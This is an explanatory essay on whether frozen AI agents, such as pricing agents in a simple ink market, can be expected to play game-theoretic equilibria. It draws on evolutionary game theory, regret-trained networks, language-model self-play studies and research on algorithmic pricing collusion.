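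In one-shot games with two actions per player, the result reversed, and the further-trained model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons. Its probabilities also correlated more strongly with equilibrium on average, at 0.41 compared with 0.28. Human choices in these games correlated with equilibrium at 0.62, so moving towards equilibrium partly meant moving towards human behaviour. In the bargaining games, the further-trained models did better in the first round and much worse once there was a history to respond to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that further training favours behaviour that people approve of over behaviour that they often show but don't endorse, such as retaliation.

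Tuning with a KL penalty of strength α only reweights the pretrained model's probabilities. If the pretrained model chooses Top 96% of the time and Bottom otherwise, the grader must score Bottom about 3.2α higher than Top for the tuned model to choose them equally often. The score also measures what the grader prefers, which may not be what earns the most against an opponent.

Later training can still largely remove a habit learned in pretraining. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) follows one small model, OLMo 2 1B, through its training stages. After pretraining alone, a record that a move had failed made the model more likely to repeat that move, mainly because the record included the move's text. Preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, removed most of this effect, while training on tasks with automatic checks changed little. However, the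 model was copying nearby text rather than imitating human players.

Reasoning models seem to copy human play the least. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, every reasoning model cooperated in every round, while models without reasoning often failed to cooperate. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that instructions could bring OpenAI's o3 close to optimal play, but that it was harder to make the later GPT-5 behave like a human novice. Neither result shows that these models learned equilibrium by playing, because they may instead have become better at working out which action is best.

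### Whose learning the model inherits

Even a perfect copy of human play justifies equilibrium only if the people in the texts had reached one. Nagel's subjects moved towards 0 when they played repeatedly and saw the results, so a model that copied their first guesses would play as they did before they learned. People also learned against other people, so a pricing habit that was profitable against sellers who sometimes did not retaliate against a price cut may not be a best response to another company's model.

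The case for copying is strongest in coordination games, where separate self-play runs can settle on different equilibria. Models from two vendors, trained on much the same text, could both keep left in Britain without having trained together, because British drivers settled the convention and writers recorded it. In matching pennies, a shared habit helps whichever player can exploit it. In the ink market, if sellers in the training texts mostly kept their prices high, both agents may do the same, although that isn't an equilibrium of the one-day game.

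## The view that selection among models does the learning

A language model that copies people inherits what people learned, but the fourth reply to the sceptic doesn't require any player to have learned anything. In evolutionary game theory, each player can keep one fixed strategy for life, while the population adapts because successful strategies become more common. Such a theory is therefore compatible with frozen weights.

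### Players that never learn

Nash's "mass action" story doesn't go this far, because its participants gather evidence about which strategies work best and switch to them. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) removed the switching in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Their players are animals that inherit a way of fighting and pass it on to their offspring. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) likewise describes the theory's players as "all programmed to use some strategy".

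Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists had usually answered that restraint benefits the species, but this doesn't explain why an individual that fought harder wouldn't leave more offspring.

To find out, they simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Winning added 60 to a contestant's payoff and a serious injury subtracted 100. Hawk always fights dangerously, Mouse never does and flees from anyone who does, and Retaliator fights dangerously only in reply. Prober-Retaliator does the same but also attacks occasionally, and keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't hit back. The table gives the average payoffs for these four.

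| Payoff to | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

In a population of Hawks, a Mouse scores 19.5 while the Hawks score -19.5 each, so Hawks can't remain the only type. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk scores -18.1 while the Retaliators score 29. Restraint therefore benefits the individual, as long as the others retaliate.

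Each strategy is a fixed rule that responds to the opponent's earlier moves in the same contest and uses no information from previous contests. A frozen agent that reads its context and keeps no memory file has the same structure.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price asked which strategies could resist a small number of mutants. Write u(a, b) for the average payoff of strategy a against strategy b. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m:

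1. u(s, s) ≥ u(m, s), and
2. if u(s, s) = u(m, s), then u(s, m) > u(m, m).

Rare mutants nearly always meet s, so they die out if they earn less against it than s does. The first condition also makes s a best response to itself, so a population in which everyone uses s is at a Nash equilibrium. The second condition applies when mutants do as well against s as s does. Their numbers can then grow by chance until they often meet each other, so s must do better against them than they do against each other.

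Retaliator shows why ties matter. Mice and Retaliators each earn 29 against either type. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator evolutionarily stable because no other strategy does better against it, but it fails their second condition. Nothing stops the share of Mice from drifting upwards, and once it exceeds 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator earns more than Retaliator.

A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who switches alone does worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a strategy that forms a strict equilibrium with itself is always evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. But some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy. The only candidate there is to play each move with equal probability, and a mutant that always plays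 rock does just as well as that mixture, both against the mixture and against other mutants.

### A population that mixes although nobody in it does

The Hawk-Dove game is a simpler model of the same conflict. Two animals compete for a resource of value V. A Hawk fights until one side is injured, at a cost of C, or backs down. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoffs are:

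| Payoff to | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share h of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's expected payoff is −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h and a Dove's is 1 − h. These are equal when h = 1/2. Otherwise the rarer type earns more and multiplies, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, although each animal always plays the same strategy.

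A population of identical animals that each toss a coin would look the same from outside. The coin-tossing strategy is also evolutionarily stable, because every strategy earns 1/2 against it, and it earns 2(p − 1/2)² more against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability p than the mutant earns against itself.

This matters because the language models that Foster tested were poor at randomising. A market could still reach a mixed equilibrium if shops used different models and each model always repeated its own choice.

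The equilibrium then describes the market, not any particular encounter. If pairs form at random, a quarter of the contests are between two Hawks and a quarter are between two Doves. In each of these contests, either animal would have gained by switching. An economist could use the theory to predict how often each outcome occurs across thousands of markets, but not what two particular shops will do.

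Selection also doesn't maximise what the population earns. Everyone averages 0.5 at the equilibrium, while a population of Doves would average 1.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary stability concerns a population that is already in place. To describe how a population gets there, theorists most often use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. If x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, u_i is the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and ū is the average payoff of everyone, then

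dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū).

For the Hawk-Dove game above, this becomes dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). The population doesn't change if h is 0, 1/2 or 1, but only 1/2 corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. A population of Doves stays the same only because it contains no Hawks to multiply. If a single Hawk family were added, Hawks would spread.

Hofbauer and Sigmund list the general connections between rest points and equilibria for a single population:

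- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium attracts all populations that start close enough to it.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and its shares converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

The converse of each of these statements is false. An evolutionarily stable strategy also attracts nearby populations, but some rest points that do so are not evolutionarily stable.

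The last item on the list depends on convergence, which may not happen. In rock-paper-scissors where a win adds 0.55 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1, the population spirals away from the equilibrium. Nearly the whole population plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and each phase comes closer to eliminating the other two strategies. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the population converges instead. With four strategies, simulations can produce chaos.

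The equation also can't bring back a strategy that has disappeared. At the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, Weibull contrasted imitation, where individuals only copy strategies already in use, with innovation, where some try unused strategies that would earn more than average. Every rest point is a Nash equilibrium under innovation, but under imitation a population can stay at a bad strategy forever because nobody has anything better to copy.

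At the same seminar, Selten compared evolution to a streetcar. A population can stay at a temporary stop for a long time, until a new mutant boards and sets it moving again. In the genetic model that he and Hammerstein studied, only a Nash equilibrium can be the final stop.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the replicator equation to habits of using AI. In its model, people who let AI produce most of their work displace people who use it only for suggestions, even though groups of the latter become more skilled in the long run. The equation would work the same way for a population of models instead of people.

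### Rare mistakes and the choice of equilibrium

In the driving game, "keep left" and "keep right" are both evolutionarily stable, so selection alone can lead to either. Two 1993 papers, one by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and the other Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that occasional mistakes could make the long-run prediction unique. Young's players choose a best response to incomplete information about past play, and sometimes err. When errors are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which theorists call stochastically stable.

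Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, illustrate the result with this game:

| Payoff to | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

Everyone is better off if all choose A. But B is the better choice when more than 40% of the others choose it. Theorists call B risk-dominant because it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to choose A or B.

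Suppose ten players repeatedly choose between A and B. In each period, each player chooses a best response to what the others did last time, except for a 1% chance of choosing the opposite. If everyone is choosing A, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to tip the group to B, which happens about once in 500,000 periods. Tipping it back takes seven, which happens about once in 860 billion periods. The group therefore spends nearly all its time at B, although the payoff is higher at A.

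But if a period is a day, the group would wait almost 1,400 years on average before its first move from A to B. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites Ellison's 1993 observation that such waits can be very long, though they may be shorter if the population can move through a series of similar states. For a market that lasts only a few years, the starting point may predict behavior better than stochastic stability does.

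Bergin and Lipman raised a deeper objection. If mistakes are experiments, players should experiment less when they are already earning 8. If mistakes occur once in 10,000 choices instead of once in 100 when fewer than four players are choosing B, the prediction reverses and the group spends about 98% of its time at A. They proved that any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes can also be the outcome with very rare mistakes, if the mistake rates are chosen suitably. Predicting a risk-dominant equilibrium therefore requires knowing why players deviate and how often they deviate in each situation.

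The players in these models revise their choices, so they correspond to the shops that choose which agent to license, not to the frozen agents. A shop with a profitable agent has little reason to try another, and Bergin and Lipman had in mind this kind of difference in willingness to experiment.

### Markets as a form of selection

Economists have long used a similar argument about firms. Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms by profit, whatever their owners intended, so the survivors may look as if they had optimised even if they were just lucky. According to Weibull's summary, Friedman later claimed that only profit-maximising firms survive in the long run. Nelson and Winter described firms as following routines, which persist from year to year and spread as profitable firms grow. A frozen pricing agent is a routine that doesn't change until someone replaces it.

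The argument has several known limits. A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, so the best routine in use may be far from the best one possible. Luck can keep a badly run firm alive for years. A profitable firm may also pay out its earnings instead of expanding, so its routines don't spread.

Weibull also noted that Friedman's argument concerns non-strategic competition, where firms don't respond to each other. When they do, the most successful firm may not be the one that maximises its profit. Suppose two ink shops each earn 6 a day at the low price, but one can set a predatory price that earns it 5 and leaves its rival with 1. If investors move their money to whichever of the two shops earned more, the predator grows even though it gave up profit. It shrinks if they instead compare it with thousands of shops in other towns that earn 6.

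### Models as the members of a population

Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies evolutionary theory to language models. The organism is a whole trained model, frozen at deployment. Gradient descent within one training run counts as the organism's development, and selection acts between lineages of models as developers copy, modify or abandon them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats fine-tuning from an earlier model as inheritance, and assumes that models with high scores attract more users and so have more descendants.

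For the ink market, the parts of the theory might correspond as follows.

| Evolutionary theory | Market for pricing agents |
|---|---|
| Individual | One shop's copy of a model, with its prompt |
| Strategy | The policy that the model and prompt produce together |
| Frequency | The share of shops using that policy |
| Reproduction | New licences, fine-tunes and later releases |
| Mutation | Changes to the training data, training method or prompt |
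| Fitness | How quickly shops adopt the policy, minus how quickly they drop it |

The individual has to include the prompt, because a shop that rewrites its instructions can change its agent's prices without changing a single weight.

### What the comparison requires

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which reports a simulation of language models competing for income, cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, heredity and differential propagation. Those conditions are enough for some kind of evolution, but evolution will lead towards equilibrium in a particular game only if they hold for the way the agents play that game.

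When a vendor sells another licence for the same model, the new copy has exactly the same weights, so heredity is perfect. Heredity is much less certain from one release to the next. A successor may share most of its parent's training data and still price ink differently, in which case the parent's success is weak evidence of how the successor will play.

Selection can only spread policies that variation has produced. Suppose thousands of towns each have two ink shops. Every shop licenses an agent for ten days at a time, and policies that earn more get more of the next licences. If all the agents post the high price until a rival undercuts them and the low price from then on, each earns 100 over the ten days. An agent that always posts the low price would earn only 68 against them, so it can't spread.

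But an agent that always posts the high price would also earn 100, so its share can drift like the Mice's. Once that share passes 44%, always posting the low price becomes the most profitable policy. A new release could also undermine the high prices by retaliating in the same way but undercutting on the tenth day, which would earn it 104. Until a vendor offers that policy, the market can look settled without being at an equilibrium of the ten-day game.

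Developers create variants deliberately, whereas genetic mutation is blind. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Deliberate improvement can quickly supply a missing strategy, as in Weibull's case of innovation, but it moves the market towards equilibrium only if developers are trying to improve how the agent plays the game.

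Fitness must also depend on payoffs in that game. Dalla Riva measures a model's fitness by its performance on many tasks and assumes that this fitness doesn't depend on which other models are common. That assumption rules out a pricing game, in which the best price depends on rivals' prices. Shops may also choose a model because it is cheap or writes good emails. If one agent earns 4 a day less from pricing than another but its licence costs 5 a day less, it will spread even though it is worse at pricing.

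*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) analyses selection among players' ways of understanding a game, rather than among AI models, based on total payoff across many situations. Under such selection, poor play in one game can survive if good results elsewhere make up for it. This could easily happen with a general-purpose language model, since pricing is a tiny part of what people use it for. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that fitness is not guaranteed to rise when AI systems design their successors, and that higher fitness is beneficial only if it matches usefulness.

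The environment has to change more slowly than selection acts. Suppose a better pricing agent starts with 1% of the market. If the ratio of shops using it to shops using its rivals grows 10% per quarter, the agent needs about 12 years to reach half the market. If the ratio doubles every quarter, it still needs about 20 months. If vendors replace their models every year, the competition changes before the agent reaches half the market in either case.

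The replicator equation also assumes an infinite population, or describes only the average over many populations. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in Nash's mass-action interpretation when populations are finite. In the Hawk-Dove game, for instance, five models with equal market shares can't divide evenly between the two strategies.

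Many shops don't make a large population if they all use the same few models, because a developer with a large market share can account for its own effect on the market. Suppose that one developer supplies a share s of the ink shops, that rivals are paired at random each day, and that all other agents post the low price. If the developer makes all its agents post high, its customers earn an average of 2 + 8s a day, compared with 6 if they post low. A developer that supplies more than half the market can therefore raise its customers' average profit by posting high, although the low price is best for each shop separately.

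At a share of 60%, the vendor's customers would earn 6.8 and other vendors' customers would earn 10.8. Shops that noticed the difference would switch vendors, pushing the share back towards half, but long contracts or a lack of good alternatives could stop them.

A large developer can also change the convention in a coordination game with a single model update. In Bergin and Lipman's example, a group of ten switches from A to B only after four players independently make mistakes in the same period. If four of the ten use the same model, one update from its developer is enough.

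## Whether equilibrium play carries over to games not seen in training

A frozen agent rarely meets the exact game it trained on. If the wholesale price of ink changes, the two shops face a new payoff table, which theorems about repeated play of the old table don't cover. Kreps, Fudenberg and Levine supposed that players carry lessons between similar games, but didn't specify how. Condorelli and Furlan tested this idea with two networks that were almost never trained on the same game twice. The networks then played more new games with their weights frozen.

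### A billion different games

Each network receives both players' payoffs, which come to eight numbers in a two-action game, and outputs a mixed strategy. Let R be what the network could have gained in that game by switching to a best response, and u its own payoff. Training reduces R², whose gradient in the network's weights is

∇R² = −2R ∇u.

Each update raises the network's payoff against its opponent's current strategy, but the updates get smaller as the network approaches a best response. Training the network to maximise its payoff directly did not converge.

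Matching pennies shows why squaring regret helps. Let x and y be the distances of the two players' probabilities of heads from 1/2, and suppose the players adjust those probabilities in very small steps. Ordinary gradient steps keep them circling the equilibrium. Steps that reduce squared regret make |x|³ + |y|³ fall whenever x and y are both nonzero, so the players spiral in towards it, though more and more slowly.

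The table gives scores averaged over about 130,000 new games of each size. The score is the larger of the two players' possible gains, as a share of that player's payoff range.

| Test games | Trained networks | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions each | 0.001 | 0.259 |
| Two actions, no pure equilibrium | 0.007 | 0.154 |
| Three actions each | 0.012 | 0.213 |
| Three actions, no pure equilibrium | 0.034 | 0.188 |
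| Four actions each | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Five actions each | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The ink shops' payoffs span 12 units, so a score of 0.012 would mean that neither shop could gain more than about 0.14 a day. These scores are averages, and in the worst 1% of three-action games, at least one player could gain 14% or more of its payoff range.

The networks learned pure equilibria early. Average regret fell to about 0.025 within 250,000 games, and much of the remaining training slowly improved their play on mixed equilibria. This makes sense because a network can find a pure equilibrium by comparing payoffs but must solve equations to find a mixed one. Condorelli and Furlan extrapolated from the learning curve and estimated that the three-action networks would need another 55 billion training steps to match the two-action ones.

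### Which games training must include

The test games were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training games. In a harder test, Condorelli and Furlan rescaled and shifted the payoffs, which doesn't change what either player should do but produces numbers outside the training range. The average score rose only from 0.001 to 0.005.

They also trained a pair of networks on each of three different quarters of the two-action games and tested each pair on the remaining games. The first quarter included every type of strategic situation, and the average score was 0.007. The second left out games where the column player's first action was dominant, along with half of the games that had several equilibria or only a mixed one, and the average score was 0.036. The third left out most games with only a mixed equilibrium, among other games, and the average score was 0.206. On games with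 only a mixed equilibrium, this third pair scored 0.513, far worse than random play.

An economist therefore needs to know what kinds of games an agent trained on, not just how many. A pricing agent trained only in markets where the best price is stable may do badly in markets where shops must keep the timing of their discounts unpredictable.

### Which equilibrium the networks choose

When a two-action game has several equilibria, the networks nearly always choose the risk-dominant one. This is the pure equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they lose if they switch actions while the other player doesn't. In Bergin and Lipman's example, a player who switches from "both A" gets 4 instead of 8, and one who switches from "both B" gets 0 instead of 6. The products are 4 × 4 = 16 and 6 × 6 = 36, so "both B" is risk-dominant.

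When several equilibria existed, the networks chose the risk-dominant one in 99% of two-action games and 76% of three-action games. When another equilibrium was better for both players, the networks still chose the risk-dominant one in 98% of two-action games and 65% of three-action games. The two-action result matches the prediction of stochastic stability, but the networks reached it without playing any game repeatedly.

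This consistency also affects whether agents from separate training runs will clash. Condorelli and Furlan found that repeating the training from different random starts made little difference to behaviour. If every run produces an agent that chooses the risk-dominant equilibrium, agents from different runs can coordinate in most two-action games.

The driving game is an exception. Both products are 1, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. The networks mix in nearly symmetric games of this kind, so two of them would crash about half the time.

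Because a network's output changes continuously with the payoffs, it must pass through mixtures that aren't equilibria when a small change in the payoffs makes a different equilibrium risk-dominant and the network switches to it. Condorelli and Furlan found higher regret near the payoffs where the risk-dominant equilibrium changes.

In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) tried to teach networks to prefer the equilibrium that is better for both players. The networks first trained on about 2 million stag hunts, games like Bergin and Lipman's in which the better equilibrium is riskier. They then chose the better equilibrium in 99.5% of test cases where it was the riskier one. After they trained on 3 million random games, this preference had largely disappeared.

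Sampat's networks still scored 0.14 on average on random games, so they were much further from equilibrium than Condorelli and Furlan's. The experiment shows that later training can erase a convention, but is weaker evidence about which convention would replace it after longer training.

### What the networks know about their opponents

The result doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem, because these networks take both players' payoffs as input and so aren't uncoupled. The opponent's payoffs help a network predict what the opponent will do, even though each network is trained only to raise its own payoff.

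When Condorelli and Furlan removed the opponent's payoffs from the input, each network learned to choose the action that earned the most against a random opponent. It could do no better, because the researchers had drawn the two players' payoffs independently, so a network could not infer anything about its opponent's payoffs from its own.

In the asymmetric matching pennies game that Foster gave to language models, a Row player trained this way would always choose Top when k is 8, because Top earns more on average against a random opponent. At equilibrium, Row chooses Top only half the time. In the one-day ink game, hiding the rival's payoffs would do no harm, because the low price is best whatever the rival does.

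Real businesses fall between these two cases. An ink shop can't read its rival's accounts, but if both buy from the same wholesaler, it can infer something about the rival's costs from its own. An agent trained on games with related payoffs might learn to use that information.

The baseline experiment also let each network see the opponent's exact mixed strategy in training, whereas a shop sees only the price its rival posts. When Condorelli and Furlan used sampled actions instead, the networks still learned pure equilibria, but their average score in games with only a mixed equilibrium worsened from 0.007 to 0.06. When they also replaced squared regret with ordinary regret, the score worsened to 0.18 and training failed to settle.

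The trouble with squared regret is that it penalises variable results. Suppose Row chooses Top with probability p and Column chooses Left with probability q. With k at 8, Row loses $70 by choosing Bottom against Left and $10 by choosing Top against Right, so the average squared regret is

q(1 − p)² 70² + (1 − q)p² 10².

If Column also minimises its own squared regret, the two settle at p = 7/8 and q = 1/8. Column plays as it would at the Nash equilibrium, but Row chooses Top 87.5% of the time instead of 50%. This resembles the human tendency to favour Top, but it comes entirely from the choice of training loss.

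Other simplifications make the experiment easier than deployment. The games have at most five actions and a single round and are fully described by a payoff table, and the networks play with partners from the same training run. A deployed pricing agent has to work out what game it is in from sales records and instructions before it can apply what it learned about payoff tables.

### Learning to follow a shared signal

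Agents that train together can lose their coordination at deployment, as in the game of Chicken. A signal that both agents receive after deployment could restore coordination if they have learned to use the signal.

Sampat gave networks private signals from an umpire, as in the definition of correlated equilibrium. Networks trained on ordinary squared regret ignored the signals and played a Nash equilibrium. Regret is already zero at any Nash equilibrium, so training didn't push them to use the signals. In Chicken, for example, players who ignore the umpire can each dare with probability 1/3 and earn about 4.67 on average. If they instead follow an umpire who randomly picks one of the three outcomes without a collision, each earns 5 on average.

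Sampat then changed the loss to squared swap regret, which measures what a player could gain by responding differently to each recommendation. The networks learned to follow the signals, and they also followed them in coordination games outside the training set. The behavior that carries over to new games therefore depends on the training loss as well as the training games.

### Language models trained on games

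Researchers usually train language models by self-play to improve the models' general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides, and the reward for each side's moves was that side's win or loss. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

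Liu and colleagues also tested the models on games outside the training set. The table gives win rates in percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| After self-play on three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

Self-play clearly helped, but instruction tuning produced most of the same improvement. Much of the gain from self-play may therefore come from understanding the rules and giving valid answers rather than from strategy learned against an improving opponent.

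Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, used a language model to write many more games, with 336 variants across 29 families. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's self-play, which raised the smaller model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Its own self-play then added 2.4 points. Variety helped here too. With the amount of training data held fixed, going from 4 to 23 families raised the average after imitation from 59.1% to 63.5%.

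Two of their comparisons suggest that the benchmark gains came mainly from written reasoning. When the model imitated the larger model's moves without the reasoning behind them, its average fell to 28.8%. When it imitated the larger model's solutions to problems that weren't games, its average reached 60.8%, about the same as with the three *SPIRAL* games.

Better reasoning might help a model find an equilibrium, but neither benchmark scores nor win rates measure how much an opponent could exploit the model. In *SPIRAL*, the model won 50–52% of its games against slightly earlier versions of itself, as two similar players would whether or not they were near equilibrium. Neither project used a KL penalty in self-play, so the convergence theorems for penalised training don't apply.

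*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows that results against one opponent can mislead. A small model trained by reinforcement learning on single positions of a board game drew all 16 full games against one frontier model. But only 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal against a perfect opponent, and it lost 84 games to stronger models.

### Measuring exploitability in new games

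In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B unnamed payoff tables for zero-sum games and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. They counted an answer as a success if its exploitability, the players' average gain from switching strategies, was below 10% of the payoff range. The model did well on famous games, but even with four attempts per game it succeeded on only 34% of random two-action games and 2% of random five-action games.

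Nie and colleagues then trained one version of it to imitate exact solutions to two- and three-action games, and rewarded another for low exploitability in them. On new five-action games, the imitation version succeeded 33% of the time on the first attempt and 61% with four attempts. The reward-trained version succeeded 21% of the time on the first attempt and 37% with four. A simple rule that picks the action with the best worst case succeeded 28% of the time, so the reward-trained version did worse than the rule on first attempts.

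Neither version could solve random games with twelve actions. But when the researchers expanded three-action games to twelve actions by adding dominated ones, the version trained on solutions succeeded 95% of the time. It had apparently learned to discard dominated actions and solve the smaller game that remained. This skill carries over to some larger games, but not to those where many actions matter.

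In this training, one model proposed both strategies and a formula scored them together, so it was not self-play. Nie and colleagues proved that an obvious way of turning it into self-play would teach the model nothing about strategy. If the same answer receives a reward of r as player 1 and −r as player 2, and both rewards enter the same update, their effects cancel exactly. *SPIRAL* avoids this by applying each side's reward only to that side's moves.

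The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to calculate approximate equilibria for some new games. It doesn't show that the model learned to play them by competing. A model that can calculate a mixed strategy may also be unable to play it, since most of the models Foster tested couldn't follow stated probabilities without a randomiser.

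## Whether trained policies stay in equilibrium against new opponents

Condorelli and Furlan tested their networks on new games, but with partners from the same training run. When two ink shops license agents from different vendors, each agent faces a new rival, though the game may be familiar. The new rival should matter little if training gives each agent a strategy that works by itself, but if training only creates a convention between two particular agents, separating them should destroy it.

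Pricing programs provide the cleanest test, because researchers can train thousands of pairs in a simulated market, freeze them and swap the partners.

### Two pricing programs that learn together

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell competing products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm chooses among 15 prices, from just below the one-period equilibrium price to just above the monopoly price.

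A program called a Q-learner sets each firm's price. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its table has an entry for every combination of a situation and a price, 3,375 in all. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in situation s. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, p) becomes (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ × the highest entry in the next situation].

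In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight δ on the next period was 0.95. Each program usually charged the price with the highest entry but sometimes tried a random one. Random trials became rarer over time, falling below 2% of choices after a million periods. Training stopped when neither program's preferred prices had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% at the one-period equilibrium to 100% at full monopoly. Profits averaged 85% across 1,000 training sessions. The average fell to 16% when the discount factor δ was 0.35, as one would expect if high prices depended on concern for future profits. In about half the sessions, both programs played best responses to each other in the situations that arose. The average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%.

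To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The researchers interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme, which distinguishes collusion from prices that are high by mistake. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further. This makes sense as punishment, but the researchers thought it would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

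### Changing partners

Calvano and colleagues also paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20% before further learning partly restored it. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that collusion in such experiments returns after roughly 40,000 periods. That is about 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes, or 110 years if they change once a day, as in the ink market, and frozen programs would not relearn.

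Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, then froze their tables so that they stopped learning. They measured collusion on a price scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. The programs averaged 0.67 when playing their training partners and 0.13 in 2,000 random matches between programs from different pairs.

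Strangers whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better, averaging 0.14. Disagreement about which price to charge therefore didn't explain the failures. Each pair had learned its own way of returning to high prices from other situations, and programs from different pairs usually couldn't get back to high prices together.

Strangers' average price was close to the one-period equilibrium, but they weren't playing that equilibrium. Some matches stayed at the lowest available price, while others were spread over a range of higher prices. Assuming one-period equilibrium would therefore give roughly the right average price but the wrong behaviour for most individual pairs. Luo and colleagues found that strangers who didn't adapt could even earn less than they would at the competitive price.

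### Whether the original pairs were in equilibrium

All but one of the original pairs were out of equilibrium too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first confirmed that a forced one-period price cut lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs. They then calculated each program's best response to its partner's frozen table, allowing for all of the partner's reactions. Switching to it would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and only one pair contained two such programs.

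A longer plan can raise profit even when a single price cut doesn't. Suppose one ink shop's agent always posts the high price. The rival's agent also posts the high price, except on the day after the shop undercuts it, when it posts the low price. The table shows the shop's total profit under three plans.

| After day | Always high | Low on day 1 only | Always low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
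| 2 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 | 40 |

If the shop posts the low price once and then returns to its old policy, it ends up 4 behind what it would have earned by never deviating. If it always posts the low price, it is ahead after every odd day and never behind, because the rival returns to its high price after each day when both prices are low. A shop that values earlier profits more would prefer to always post the low price, but testing a one-day cut would not reveal this.

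Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this explains why their result differs from that of Calvano and colleagues, who found equilibrium in half the sessions. As they read the earlier procedure, it tested changes one step at a time, and the program then returned to its own policy. Unlike the earlier study, they also stopped training after two million periods, whether or not behaviour had settled. When they trained five more pairs under the earlier study's stopping rule, the best response still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that incomplete training explains only part of the difference between the results.

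They also doubt that the price wars are punishment. When they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Punishing a rival for raising its price would not deter undercutting.

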